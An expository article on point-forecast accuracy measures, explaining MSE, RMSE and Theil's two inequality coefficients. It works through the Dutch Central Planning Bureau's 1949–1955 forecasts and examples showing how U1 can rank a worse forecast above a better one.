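# Theil's inequality coefficient and mean squared error: what they show about point forecasts and what they cannot

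## How the two measures are computed

A point forecast is a single number, such as a 3 per cent rise in prices next year, rather than a range or a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Mean squared error (MSE) and Theil's inequality coefficient both summarise how far a set of point forecasts fell from the outcomes. MSE is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Theil's coefficient, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil, expresses the same differences as a number without units. It has two versions, and the more useful one divides the forecaster's error by the error of a forecast of no change.

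*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology, and found that squared error was the most popular measure overall. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts used it. Neither squared error nor Theil's coefficient measures how sure the forecaster was, a limit that *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes for point-forecast measures in general.

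### Errors, horizons and test data

Here yₜ is the outcome in period t and fₜ is the forecast of it. The forecast error is eₜ = yₜ − fₜ, as in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Some authors subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, which changes the sign of the error but not its square.

A forecast's horizon is the number of periods ahead it is made. Hyndman and Koehler point out that a set of errors can arise in two ways. A forecaster can forecast each of the next twelve months from a single date, which mixes twelve horizons, or forecast one month ahead for twelve months running, which keeps the horizon fixed. Both methods give twelve errors, but their averages measure different things because the distant future is usually harder to forecast than next month.

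A model with enough parameters can fit past data closely, including its random variation, and still be useless for forecasting. *Operational Research* (2023) therefore gives as the main rule of forecast evaluation that performance should be measured on data not used to fit the model, which forecasters call an out-of-sample test. Estima, the maker of the econometrics package RATS, recommends a rolling version in the package's manual. The forecaster estimates the model on data up to some date, forecasts the periods after it, then moves the date forward and forecasts again, re-estimating the model from time to time. Longer horizons have fewer forecasts because the data run out. In the manual's example, 24 starting dates yield 24 forecasts one step ahead but only 19 at six steps.

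### The formulas

For n pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − fₜ)²

RMSE = √MSE

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − fₜ|

The MSE is in squared units, such as squared percentage points or squared degrees, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the forecast. So is the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. Suppose one forecaster misses by 1 four times, while another is exactly right three times and then misses by 4. Both have an MAE of 1, but their MSEs are 1 and 4, and their RMSEs are 1 and 2, because squaring gives the single large miss more weight than the four small ones. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors have the same size.

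The only natural benchmark for these three measures is zero. An RMSE of 2 may be good for one series and bad for another, and changing from dollars to cents multiplies it by a hundred. Even so, Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite a survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners chose the RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods across series.

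Theil's second coefficient, U2, supplies a yardstick. It is the RMSE of the forecasts divided by the RMSE of the no-change forecast, which simply repeats the last known value. At a horizon of h periods:

U2 = √[ Σ (yₜ − fₜ)² / Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋ₕ)² ]

The units cancel in U2, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts exactly as accurate as the no-change forecast, and has no upper limit. In the RATS manual's example, a forecast of US gross national product, the RMSE rises nearly fivefold, from 0.0063 one step ahead to 0.0299 six steps ahead. U2 changes little, from 0.61 to 0.57, because the errors of the no-change forecast grow about as fast.

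Theil's first coefficient, U1, has the same numerator and a different denominator:

U1 = RMSE / ( √[(1/n) Σ yₜ²] + √[(1/n) Σ fₜ²] )

The denominator of U1 is the root mean square of the outcomes plus the root mean square of the forecasts. The root mean square of the difference between two series cannot exceed the sum of their root mean squares, so U1 cannot exceed 1. Forecasts of zero in every period produce this worst possible value whatever the outcomes were, which is one of the faults that have led most writers on the subject to prefer U2.

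| Measure | Range | Reference value besides 0 (perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 upwards, squared units | none |
| RMSE | 0 upwards, original units | none |
| MAE | 0 upwards, original units | none |
| U1 | 0 to 1, no units | 1, the maximum |
| U2 | 0 upwards, no units | 1, as accurate as no change |

The denominator of U2 is the error of a no-change forecast, which is the same for all models that forecast the same outcomes, so ranking those models by U2 gives the same order as ranking them by MSE. Ranking them by U1 can give a different order because its denominator includes the models' own forecasts.

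### Two coefficients with one name

Theil proposed both coefficients, in books published in 1958 and 1966, and used the symbol U for each. Signorell writes in *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, a help page for the statistical language R, that this "has caused some confusion". According to the Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, Pindyck and Rubinfeld's econometrics text presents only U1 and the forecasting text by Makridakis, Wheelwright and Hyndman discusses only U2, so a student of either could reasonably conclude that there is just one coefficient.

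Software packages also differ in which coefficient they report. The "Theil inequality coefficient" on the EViews help page *@theil* is U1, while "Theil's U" is U2 in both Estima's software and Oracle's *Theil's U*. Oracle's page describes a value below 1 as "better than guessing", but the no-change forecast is not a guess. It uses the latest figure, and for some series it is hard to improve on. The title of macroforecast's *theil_u2* describes U2 as a ratio of MSEs, although the formula below it takes the square root. The ratio without the root is the relative MSE, which equals U2 squared. A U2 of 0.5 is therefore a relative MSE of 0.25, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the model badly.

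Published research can confuse U1 with U2. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) forecasts Indian inflation with machine-learning models. Its appendix describes "Theil's U2" as a comparison with the no-change forecast but prints the formula for U1. One quarter ahead, the paper's random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) scores 0.10 in its best-known specification, which uses both past and expected inflation. A U2 of 0.10 would mean that the random forest's RMSE was a tenth of the no-change forecast's. But the same table gives the no-change forecast a score of 0.09, when its U2 would have to be 1. The no-change forecast also has the lowest RMSE of all the models at that horizon, 0.94 against the random forest's 1.06, so the random forest's true U2 is about 1.13, slightly worse than no change.

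Four quarters ahead, the random forest is much more accurate than the no-change forecast. Its RMSE is 0.89, compared with 2.09 for no change, so U2 is about 0.43. The printed coefficient only fell from 0.10 to 0.08, so anyone relying on it would have missed that the random forest failed to beat no change at one quarter but did so by a wide margin at four.

People who report U2 may have computed it with different formulas. In *Forecast evaluation statistics*, a thread on the EViews user forum, a staff member gives a formula that divides every error by the previous outcome before squaring, so that the errors become percentages. A user applied it to twelve monthly forecasts and got 0.944, while EViews printed 0.971 because it leaves out the first month. The formula for U2 given above, which has no such division, yields 1.17 on the same twelve months. The forecasts are therefore somewhat better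 than a no-change forecast if the errors are divided, and clearly worse if they are not. Two months account for most of the difference. The largest forecast error came in May, when the series was near its peak, so dividing by the previous outcome shrinks it. In December the series halved from a low level, so the division turns a small error for the no-change forecast into one of 50 per cent.

### Why squared error rewards the mean

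What forecast should someone issue who wants the lowest squared error? Let X stand for everything known when the forecast is made, Y for the outcome, and m for the conditional mean, the average outcome to expect given X. For any forecast f:

E[(Y − f)² | X] = E[(Y − m)² | X] + 2(m − f) E[Y − m | X] + (m − f)²

= Var(Y | X) + (m − f)²

The middle term is zero because Y equals m on average. The variance does not depend on f, and the last term is zero only when f equals m. The conditional mean is therefore the one forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) start from this result in *Expectations vs. Realities*, their study of forecasts many steps ahead. *Lossless Compression* (2025) derives the same result by setting the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to f, −2(m − f), to zero. As Gneiting explains, the best forecast for absolute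 error is a median, so a forecaster who knows in advance which measure will be used has reason to change the forecast.

The variance in the second line is the lowest expected squared error that any forecast based on the same information can achieve. It is low for stable series and high for volatile ones. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error can be a value that never occurs. If the outcome will be 0 or 10 with equal probability, a forecast of 5 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 0 or 10 has an expected squared error of 50.

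### Six years of Dutch consumption prices

*Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making* (Theil, 1960) lists forecasts by the Central Planning Bureau of the Netherlands for 23 economic variables, including the price of consumption goods, alongside the actual outcomes. The figures are percentage changes from the previous year. The list omits 1952 because the bureau prepared alternative forecasts for that year.

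| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared error | Squared outcome | Squared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.76 | 29.16 | 9.00 |
| 1950 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 17.64 | 84.64 | 25.00 |
| 1951 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 81.00 |
| 1953 | −3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 9.61 | 0.00 | 9.61 |
| 1954 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 12.96 | 4.00 |
| 1955 | 1.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.89 |
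| Sum | | | 11.6 | 37.06 | 227.76 | 131.50 |

The MSE is 37.06 / 6, or about 6.18 squared percentage points. Its square root, the RMSE, is 2.49 points, which is the typical size of an error when large errors are given extra weight. The MAE is 2.17 points. Nearly half of the squared error comes from 1950, when the bureau expected prices to rise by 5 per cent and they rose by 9.2. The forecast was too low in five of the six years, and the average error over all six was 1.9 points too low.

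For U2, the no-change forecast is that prices change by 0 per cent. Its errors are therefore the outcomes themselves, and their squares sum to 227.76. This gives U2 = √(37.06 / 227.76), or about 0.40, so the bureau's RMSE was 40 per cent of the RMSE from assuming stable prices. The relative MSE is 0.16. Compared with the no-change forecast, the bureau cut the RMSE by 60 per cent and the MSE by 84 per cent, and either figure is a correct description of the reduction in error if the measure is named. In 1953 prices did not change, so the no-change forecast was exactly right, while the bureau's forecast was off by 3.1 percentage points.

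U1 also uses the root mean square of the forecasts, which is 4.68. The root mean square of the outcomes is 6.16, so U1 = 2.49 / (6.16 + 4.68), about 0.23. This value is closer to 0 than to 1, but it supports few other conclusions. In particular, it does not mean that the bureau's error was 23 per cent of another forecaster's.

The bureau's U2 of 0.40 is less impressive than it looks, because Dutch prices were rising in most of these years and a forecast of stable prices is easy to beat when everybody can see inflation. According to Estima's manual, almost any reasonable method will score well below 1 on a series with a strong trend. A harder benchmark is the forecast that prices will change at the same rate as last year. With the changes given in Theil's table, including those for 1948 (4.0) and 1952 (−0.8), the six forecasts would have been 4.0, 5.4, 9.2, −0.8, 0 and 3.6. Their squared errors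 sum to 37.40, against 37.06 for the bureau's forecasts, so the ratio of the bureau's RMSE to the benchmark's is 0.995.

The same forecasts give a U2 of 0.40 if the price level is being forecast and 0.995 if the inflation rate is, since "no change" then means repeating last year's rate. The bureau's econometric model therefore did about as well as copying last year's inflation rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the bureau because the table contains revised figures that nobody had when the forecasts were due, and six years is a very small sample.

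Theil distinguished measuring the accuracy of a set of forecasts from verifying the procedure that produced them. Measuring accuracy means comparing numbers that already exist, which requires no assumptions about probability. To verify a procedure, the forecaster must first state how its errors should behave, for instance that they average zero in the long run, and then someone must test whether they do. The Dutch forecasters had made no such statement. An MSE or a U2 therefore describes past forecasts, but the people who consult it usually want to know whether to trust the model's next one.

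## The Dutch government's forecasts, 1949–1955: why Theil compared forecasts with no change

The Central Planning Bureau made forecasts to help ministers choose policies, and Theil's reasons for comparing those forecasts with no change come from that use. In *Econometric Research in the Early 1950s*, Theil (1990) recalled working at the bureau from 1952 to 1955, where the task was to build a new econometric model for the Netherlands. Theil decided to study forecast accuracy and the use of forecasts in policy at the same time. Theil reported the results in the 1958 book and, when more forecasts became available, wrote a second book, *Applied economic forecasting* (1966).

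### 134 forecasts and two simple rivals

Each year the bureau published a Central Economic Plan, with forecasts that came from a system of equations (27 in the plan for 1955). The bureau first estimated the exogenous variables, which are determined outside the system, such as import prices and the wage level. It then solved the equations for the endogenous variables, such as consumption and employment.

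Theil compared 134 forecasts of yearly percentage changes in 23 variables with the outcomes. The forecasts covered 1949 to 1955, except 1952. Twelve per cent were turning-point errors, mostly forecasts with the wrong sign. Another 65 per cent had the right sign but were too small, and 24 per cent were too large. Based on a line fitted to the forecasts and outcomes, the predicted changes were on average 70 per cent of the actual ones.

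A no-change forecast predicts no direction, so it cannot get the direction wrong, but its error equals the full change. Repeating last year's change got the direction wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and overshot about as often as it undershot. Theil judged from scatter diagrams that both methods were worse than the bureau's forecasts, and later added mean absolute errors (MAEs) in a reply to critics. The bureau's MAE was lower than that of repeating last year's change for 18 of the 23 variables, higher for four, and equal for consumption prices.

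The choice of rival matters more than that count suggests. The yearly figures in Theil's table yield these ratios of root mean squared errors for five of the variables:

| Variable | U2 (against no change) | RMSE ratio against last year's change |
|---|---|---|
| Import prices | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Value of goods exports | 0.30 | 1.87 |
| Consumption prices | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Private-sector employment | 0.52 | 0.66 |
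| Imports of services | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The export forecasts are the second best of the five by U2, which compares them with a forecast of no change, but easily the worst when compared with a forecast that repeats last year's change. Exports rose by about 40 per cent a year from 1949 to 1951, so any forecast of a large rise would have beaten no change. A forecast that repeated the previous year's rise would have been within six percentage points each time, whereas the bureau's was off by almost 15 points in 1949.

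Theil admitted that the bureau had some advantages. Strong upward trends left few turning points to miss, and some plans appeared late in the year they covered. For four of the years, Theil could instead check preliminary forecasts from around January, and about 80 per cent of those 44 forecasts were still closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change.

Theil and E. Kaptein, in the Dutch economics magazine ESB in 1959, found it unsurprising, given the trends, that the bureau's forecasts were more accurate than no change, and counted this as a modest point in the bureau's favour. Their table of accuracy used U1, which ran from 0.07 for import prices to 0.68 for imports of services. U1 can be used to rank the variables, but it doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done better. The bureau still kept the inequality coefficient. Van den Beld's *Vergelijking van voorspelling en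 realisatie als bijdrage tot economisch bestuur* (1967) used it to review the forecasts for 1953–1963 and found satisfactory progress with some weak points.

### Forecasts with the true exogenous values

A bad forecast of consumption can come from bad equations or from bad exogenous values. In a study that Theil reports, J. Lips and D. B. J. Schouten separated the two causes by putting the true exogenous values into the equations of the 1955 plan. This gave 84 forecasts of 14 variables for 1949–1954. Economists call these forecasts conditional and the bureau's published ones unconditional.

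Of the conditional forecasts, 44 per cent underestimated the change, 37 per cent overestimated it and 19 per cent had the wrong direction. The strong tendency to underestimate changes had largely disappeared. For 13 of the 14 variables, the MAE was lower than that of forecasts that repeated the previous year's change. The median ratio of the two MAEs was about a third. Theil inferred that most of the error in the published forecasts came from the exogenous values, and that the bureau must have underestimated changes in those values too.

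The inference is plausible, but the test favoured the equations. They came from years of experiment on much the same data, so this was not an out-of-sample test, as Theil and Kaptein also warned in ESB. Export volume and wages counted as largely exogenous, so the equations used the true values of two of the strongest influences on the Dutch economy. The conditional forecasts also covered different variables and included 1952, when changes were small and it was easy to get a sign wrong.

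Conditional forecasts matter because much policy advice takes that form. When a minister asks what a tax rise would do to consumption, the bureau can answer well even if it has misjudged world prices. Theil and Kaptein reassured readers that ministers need not double the bureau's estimates of policy effects.

### From a forecasting error to a loss of welfare

Theil worked out how much worse off a policy-maker is for having acted on a wrong forecast, because counts and scatter diagrams do not show this. His derivation covers many policies and variables at once, but the steps are the same with one of each.

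Let x be something that the government controls, such as public spending, and let z be something that it cares about, such as national income:

z = rx + s

Here r is the effect of one unit of spending, and s is everything that the government does not control, such as foreign demand. Suppose that the government wants z close to a target z* and dislikes large values of x. Its welfare can then take the quadratic form

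w = −(z − z*)² − cx²

where c is the weight on the cost of spending. Putting the first equation into the second and maximising gives the best level of spending:

x° = r(z* − s) / (r² + c)

The government does not know s, so it uses a forecast f in its place. Its spending is then off by r(s − f) / (r² + c), and welfare falls with the square of that mistake:

loss = (r² + c)(x − x°)² = [r² / (r² + c)] (f − s)²

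Theil's argument for squared error assumes that the government's preferences are quadratic and the economy is linear. The loss from a wrong forecast is then proportional to its squared error. This does not hold for a government that minds a slump more than an equally large boom, because its preferences are not quadratic.

The size of the loss still depends on r and c, which nobody knows well. Theil removed them by dividing by the loss from assuming that s stays at last period's value, s₀. The ratio is the "failure" of the forecast:

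failure = (f − s)² / (s₀ − s)²

Like U2, the failure is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecast of no change. Over several periods with the same r and c, the total loss divided by the total no-change loss is Σ(f − s)² / Σ(s₀ − s)², which is U2 squared, or the relative MSE against no change. A U2 of 0.5 therefore means that the government's total loss is a quarter of what it would have been if it had assumed no change.

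Theil chose no change as the unit mainly because a policy-maker can always fall back on it. A government with decent statistics can calculate last year's s, or s₀, from last year's results and policies, so it never has to accept a failure above 1. In practice, the bureau drew up each plan before the year's statistics were complete, so even s₀ was partly an estimate. Assuming no change in s is also different from leaving policy unchanged. Last year's policy rested on a forecast that was probably wrong, so the government should still adjust it to last year's actual conditions.

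In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil scored whole policy strategies on the same kind of scale, where 0 is a perfect policy and 1 is a fixed plan that ignores new information. The median strategy scored about 0.9, so it avoided only about a tenth of the loss that a perfect policy would have avoided.

### Underestimated changes

Suppose a forecaster underestimates every change by the same fraction θ. Each error is then θ times the change, and the failure is θ². Using the Dutch figure of 30 per cent, Theil obtained a failure of 0.09, which does not depend on the government's preferences or the number of variables it follows. The corresponding U2 is 0.3. A government that acted on such forecasts would avoid 91 per cent of the loss from assuming no change, which makes the bias look rather harmless.

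Underestimating changes may not be a fault. Mincer and Zarnowitz pointed out in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969) that good forecasts should vary less than outcomes. If the errors are unrelated to the predicted changes, the variance of the actual changes equals the variance of the predicted changes plus the variance of the errors. Nobody can predict the part of a change that comes from surprise, so a forecaster who tried to match the full size of actual changes would increase the squared error.

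Dividing every Dutch forecast by 0.7 would have been the wrong way to correct for understated changes. For consumption prices, the predicted changes were about 71 per cent of the actual ones, but multiplying the forecasts by 1.41 (1/0.71) would have reduced the sum of squared errors only from 37.1 to 35.1. The best multiplier, 1.23, would have reduced it to 30.4, but forecasters could not have calculated that multiplier without knowing the outcomes.

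### How a forecaster can do worse than no change

Theil called the figure of 0.09 too favourable, because real forecasts also scatter around the average. The fuller version splits the true change into a systematic part and a random part. Let a and b be the fractions of the two parts that the forecaster predicts, and let p be the systematic part's share of the loss from assuming no change. The forecaster also adds errors of his own, which contribute h in proportion to the systematic part and k in proportion to the random part. The expected failure is then

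p[(1 − a)² + h] + (1 − p)[(1 − b)² + k]

When systematic changes are large, p is close to 1 and only the first bracket matters; the second dominates when they are small. A forecaster who can predict none of the random part has b = 0, and the failure is 1 + k. The government should then ignore the forecast and assume no change, although the forecast may happen to be closer in any single year.

Theil's description of the Dutch scatter makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. For an actual change of A per cent, the squared deviations from the 70 per cent line averaged about 10 + 0.1A². If the deviations average zero, the expected squared error is 0.09A² + 10 + 0.1A², and dividing by the squared change gives

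expected failure = 0.19 + 10/A²

This is 0.29 for a change of 10 per cent. It passes 1 when the change is smaller than about 3.5 per cent.

The threshold is an average over 23 very different variables, so it would be a mistake to apply it to each of them. Private-sector employment never changed by more than 4.2 per cent in these six years, yet the bureau's relative MSE for it was 0.27. A forecaster also can't use the threshold year by year, without knowing beforehand that a change will be small. The threshold is useful for a series whose changes are nearly always small and irregular.

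### When correcting an error makes policy worse

Errors in forecasts of several variables can offset each other. A government steering the trade balance loses nothing if its forecasts of exports and imports are both too high by the same amount. If a better method corrects only the export forecast, the forecast of the balance becomes wrong, and so does the policy.

Theil gave an example with two errors, e₁ and e₂, for which the loss is proportional to

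e₁² − 1.8e₁e₂ + e₂²

If both errors are 1, the loss is 0.2. Removing the second error raises the loss to 1, although the MSE over the two variables falls from 1 to 0.5. With the first error fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when the second is 0.9, and it exceeds 0.2 when the second is below 0.8 or above 1.

Theil invented the factor of 1.8, and it does not describe an actual economy. The example does prove that a lower MSE for one variable need not mean better policy, and that U2 squared equals the welfare loss only when a single variable matters or when all the errors shrink in proportion. Theil and Kaptein made this point to Dutch readers in ESB, writing that an error of 50 million guilders is not always better than one of 100 million. They added that this does not make large errors better than small ones.

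Theil and Kaptein thought that calculating the welfare loss directly would be very difficult, though not impossible, and offered ordinary accuracy measures only as an indication of a forecast's real quality. The calculation would require someone to write down the government's preferences. Jan Tinbergen, who helped to found this approach to policy, also thought that specifying them would be too difficult, according to *How econometric models help policy makers*, a later publication of the same bureau.

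### Lehman and Knowles's objections

John Lehman and James Knowles, staff members of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, published a comment alongside Theil's paper. They objected that a method is naive only if someone picks it without asking whether it suits the series, so beating it may prove very little.

The export figures support the objection. Nobody who had seen Dutch exports grow by two fifths a year would have forecast no growth, so a U2 of 0.30 is poor evidence of skill. The objection is weaker against the derivation of failure, which uses no change only as the unit of loss and does not need it to be a sensible forecast. But a government that could have copied last year's growth rate will want to know how much better the bureau did than that, which failure does not measure.

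They also argued that forecasts should be judged by their purpose. A government may act on a projection of falling demand and so prevent the fall. The projection then has a large error because it was useful. They wrote that the test of a projection is whether another would have been a better basis for policy.

Theil's derivation largely answers this point because it starts from the decision. Extra public spending changes z but not s, so a forecast of s does not become wrong when the government responds to it. The point applies more to the 134 comparisons, which set published forecasts of consumption, employment and even the government's own purchases against what happened after policy had changed. Theil replied that any correction for such responses would be highly uncertain but would probably improve the bureau's record.

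Lehman and Knowles thought that the bureau's forecasts and a repetition of last year's change were each the more accurate about equally often, but Theil's table of errors contradicts this. Their argument was stronger on turning points. Repeating last year's change can never predict a turn. The bureau predicted about two thirds of the turns, but it also predicted eight that did not happen. Whether its forecasts were an improvement on repeating last year's change therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which an average of squared errors does not measure.

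Their own committee's forecasts show how much an evaluation can depend on its adjustments. The staff had estimated 1956 demand at $400 billion. They raised this to $413.0 billion to allow for revised data and price rises since the estimate, and compared it with the reported $412.4 billion. The adjusted estimate was excellent for the volume of demand, but the comparison leaves out inflation, which they said the analysis had not stressed enough. The Commerce Department then revised the outcome to $419.2 billion.

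### Mincer and Zarnowitz's harder benchmark

Mincer and Zarnowitz changed the denominator of Theil's ratio. Their relative MSE divides the MSE of a forecast by that of an extrapolation from the series' own past. They extrapolated with an autoregression, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values, with weights estimated from earlier data. A no-change forecast is the special case in which the latest value has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0.

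Their argument was partly about cost. They accepted Theil's view that a forecast is only as good as the decision somebody bases on it, but they could not put a dollar value on decisions. They could measure how much a forecaster reduced the error compared with extrapolation, which is cheap. A business that pays for forecasts should get more than it could have got from the past figures alone. Comparing a forecast with no change can show that it is bad, but this is too weak a test because a forecast can beat no change without being good.

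One set of American business forecasts of gross national product for 1953–1963 illustrates the difference. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, compared its RMSE of $16.7 billion with four extrapolations:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's RMSE ($ billion) | RMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.60 | 0.68 |
| Last change repeated | 19.34 | 0.86 |
| Average past change | 15.31 | 1.09 |
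| Autoregression | 15.39 | 1.09 |

The forecasters beat no change by almost a third but did worse than a simple trend. Their relative MSE against the autoregression was 1.18, the square of the last ratio before rounding. Of the nine sets of annual level forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz tested in this way, six beat the autoregression. A forecast with a relative MSE above 1 can still be useful, since it may contain information that past values lack. When Mincer and Zarnowitz corrected both the business forecasts and the autoregression for systematic errors, the relative MSE fell from 1.18 to 0.82.

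*A Simple Suggestion to Improve the Mincer-Zarnowitz Criterion* (Hatanaka, 1974) described Mincer and Zarnowitz's methods as already widely used. An autoregression is a better benchmark than no change, but unlike no change, it requires someone to choose how many past values to include. For gross national product, Mincer and Zarnowitz tried one to five quarters and kept five, which had the lowest error over the same years they used to judge the forecasters. The least accurate choice had an RMSE of $18.1 billion, and the business forecasts would have beaten it.

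## A ten-period example: how Theil's first coefficient can prefer the worse forecast

U2 can make a forecaster look too good when the no-change forecast is easy to beat. U1 has a worse fault, because a forecaster can lower it by making larger forecasts as well as by making more accurate ones.

In an example from the Economics Network, Theil's first coefficient gives the better score to the worse of two forecasts. The outcomes alternate between −1 and 1 for ten periods, an extreme version of a series that moves around zero, such as changes in firms' inventories. The first forecaster predicts 0 in the first nine periods and 0.1 in the last, when the outcome is 1. The second predicts three times the outcome, so −3 or 3. The first is wrong by 1 in nine periods and by 0.9 in the tenth, while the second is wrong by 2 every time.

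| | Near-zero forecasts | Three times the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.981 | 4 |
| RMSE | 0.990 | 2 |
| Root mean square of outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean square of forecasts | 0.032 | 3 |
| U1 | 0.960 | 0.500 |
| U2 | 0.495 | 1 |

The near-zero forecasts are closer to the outcome in every period, yet their U1 is almost twice as high. The second forecaster's RMSE is about double the first's, but the second forecaster's forecasts are so big that the denominator of U1 is nearly four times as large.

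U2 covers only nine periods because the first outcome has no predecessor. The first forecaster's squared errors sum to 8.81 and those of the no-change forecast to 36, so U2 = √(8.81/36) ≈ 0.4947. The Economics Network prints 0.4967, which is probably a slip, but the ranking is the same with either value.

If a forecast is always k times the outcome, with k positive, then U1 = |1 − k| / (1 + k), which is the same for k and 1/k. Forecasting a third of each outcome therefore gives the same U1 of 0.5 as forecasting three times each outcome, but an MSE of 0.44 instead of 4. Forecasting a hundred times each outcome gives a U1 of 0.98, which is still better than the 1 for a forecast of zero.

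The second forecaster's forecasts are informative, since dividing them by three always gives the outcome. But this doesn't justify using U1 here, because U1 doesn't measure that kind of information. Forecasts of −3 times the outcome are just as informative, since dividing them by −3 also gives the outcome, yet their U1 is 1, the worst possible value.

### Adding 100 to the Dutch forecasts

U1 also depends on how the data are expressed. For the Dutch consumption-price forecasts, it was 0.23 with forecasts and outcomes expressed as percentage changes. A rise of 5.4 per cent can equally be expressed as a price index of 105.4, with the previous year at 100. Using the index adds 100 to every forecast and outcome but leaves the errors unchanged.

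The RMSE is still 2.49, but the root mean square of the outcomes rises from 6.2 to 104.9 and that of the forecasts from 4.7 to 103.0, so U1 falls to 2.49 / 207.9, or about 0.012. U2 stays at 0.40 because its numerator and denominator both consist of differences, from which the 100 cancels. The no-change forecast's U1 also falls, from 1 when the data are percentage changes to 0.03 when they are index numbers. Anyone who knew only that U1 runs from 0 to 1 would think 0.03 an excellent result.

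Neither way of writing the data is a mistake. As Signorell notes, Theil left open whether U1 should use absolute values or changes. EViews' *Forecast Basics* describes the coefficient as "scale invariant", which is true for a change from dollars to cents but not for a change of units that moves the zero point. If the temperature is about 10 degrees Celsius and forecasts miss by 2 degrees, U1 is roughly 0.1 in Celsius and 0.0035 in kelvin. A low U1 for the price level or national income may show little more than that the series is far from zero.

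### Choosing a forecasting rule by U1

Clive Granger and Paul Newbold criticised U1 in 1973. According to Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, they objected to measures that are not monotonic functions of squared error. Such measures can give a worse score to a forecast with a lower squared error. The ten-period example is artificial, but the same thing happens with an ordinary kind of series.

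Suppose that each outcome is a fraction of the previous one plus noise:

yₜ = a yₜ₋₁ + noise

where a is between 0 and 1, and the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the past. A forecaster uses the rule fₜ = b yₜ₋₁ and has to choose a positive b. Let V be the variance of the outcomes, which average zero. The average product of an outcome and its predecessor is then aV, so over a long run

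MSE = V(1 − 2ab + b²) = V[(1 − a²) + (b − a)²]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the noise, and the second is zero when b = a, so the forecaster who uses the true fraction has the lowest MSE.

For U1, the root mean square of the outcomes is √V and that of the forecasts is b√V. Dividing the MSE by the square of their sum gives

U1² = (1 − 2ab + b²) / (1 + b)² = 1 − 2b(1 + a) / (1 + b)²

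U1 is lowest when b / (1 + b)² is highest. The derivative of this expression is (1 − b) / (1 + b)³, which is positive below b = 1 and negative above it, so U1 is lowest at b = 1. This result does not depend on a, so the no-change forecast gives the lowest U1 whatever the series is like.

With a = 0.5, four possible choices compare as follows:

| b | MSE / V | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always forecast zero) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
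| 0.5 (best possible) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.58 | 1.73 |

U1 ranks the no-change forecast above the best possible forecast, and gives the best forecast the same score as one with four times its MSE. It also gives very different scores to forecasts of zero and of no change, which are equally accurate. The MSE of the no-change forecast is 2 / (1 + a) times the lowest possible, so relying on U1 does the most harm when a is close to 0 and past values are little help in predicting future ones. Someone who chose the no-change forecast because of its U1 score would then have almost twice the necessary squared error.

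### Two ways of splitting the MSE

In the introduction to *Some Comments on the Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, reprinted as Granger (2001), Granger and Newbold ask how good a set of forecasts is and whether the forecaster could change the procedure to do better. A single average error helps answer at most the first question. To answer the second, forecasters split the MSE into parts, which they can do in two ways.

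Both begin by separating out the bias B, the average forecast minus the average outcome. Let sₒ be the standard deviation of the outcomes, sₚ that of the forecasts (dividing by n in each case), and r the correlation between the two. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors:

MSE = B² + sₒ² + sₚ² − 2r sₒsₚ

Adding and subtracting 2sₒsₚ gives the first split:

MSE = B² + (sₚ − sₒ)² + 2(1 − r)sₒsₚ

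Dividing the three terms by the MSE gives the bias, variance and covariance proportions, which add up to 1. EViews reports these proportions alongside U1. According to its manual, a good forecast should have small bias and variance proportions.

Adding and subtracting r²sₒ² instead gives the second split:

MSE = B² + (sₚ − r sₒ)² + (1 − r²)sₒ²

The last two terms, again divided by the MSE, are the regression and disturbance proportions. A straight line fitted to predict outcomes from forecasts has slope β = r sₒ / sₚ. The regression term equals (1 − β)²sₚ², so it is zero when the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.8, the forecasts spread out too much around their average, and the forecaster could have reduced the squared error by shrinking that spread by a fifth. The disturbance term is the mean squared error that remains after the best straight-line correction.

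The regression proportion for the second forecaster is 1, which is right, since dividing the forecasts by three would have removed the whole error. For the near-zero forecasts, the two splits differ. The first attributes 96 per cent of the MSE to a difference in variation, which suggests that the forecaster should have made bolder forecasts. The second attributes 9 per cent to the slope and 91 per cent to disturbance, and even the 9 per cent depends on the single forecast of 0.1 in the last period. The best straight-line correction multiplies every forecast by 11 and subtracts 0.11. It makes the last forecast perfect but reduces the MSE only from 0.98 to 0.89, and there is no reason to expect it to work in an eleventh period.

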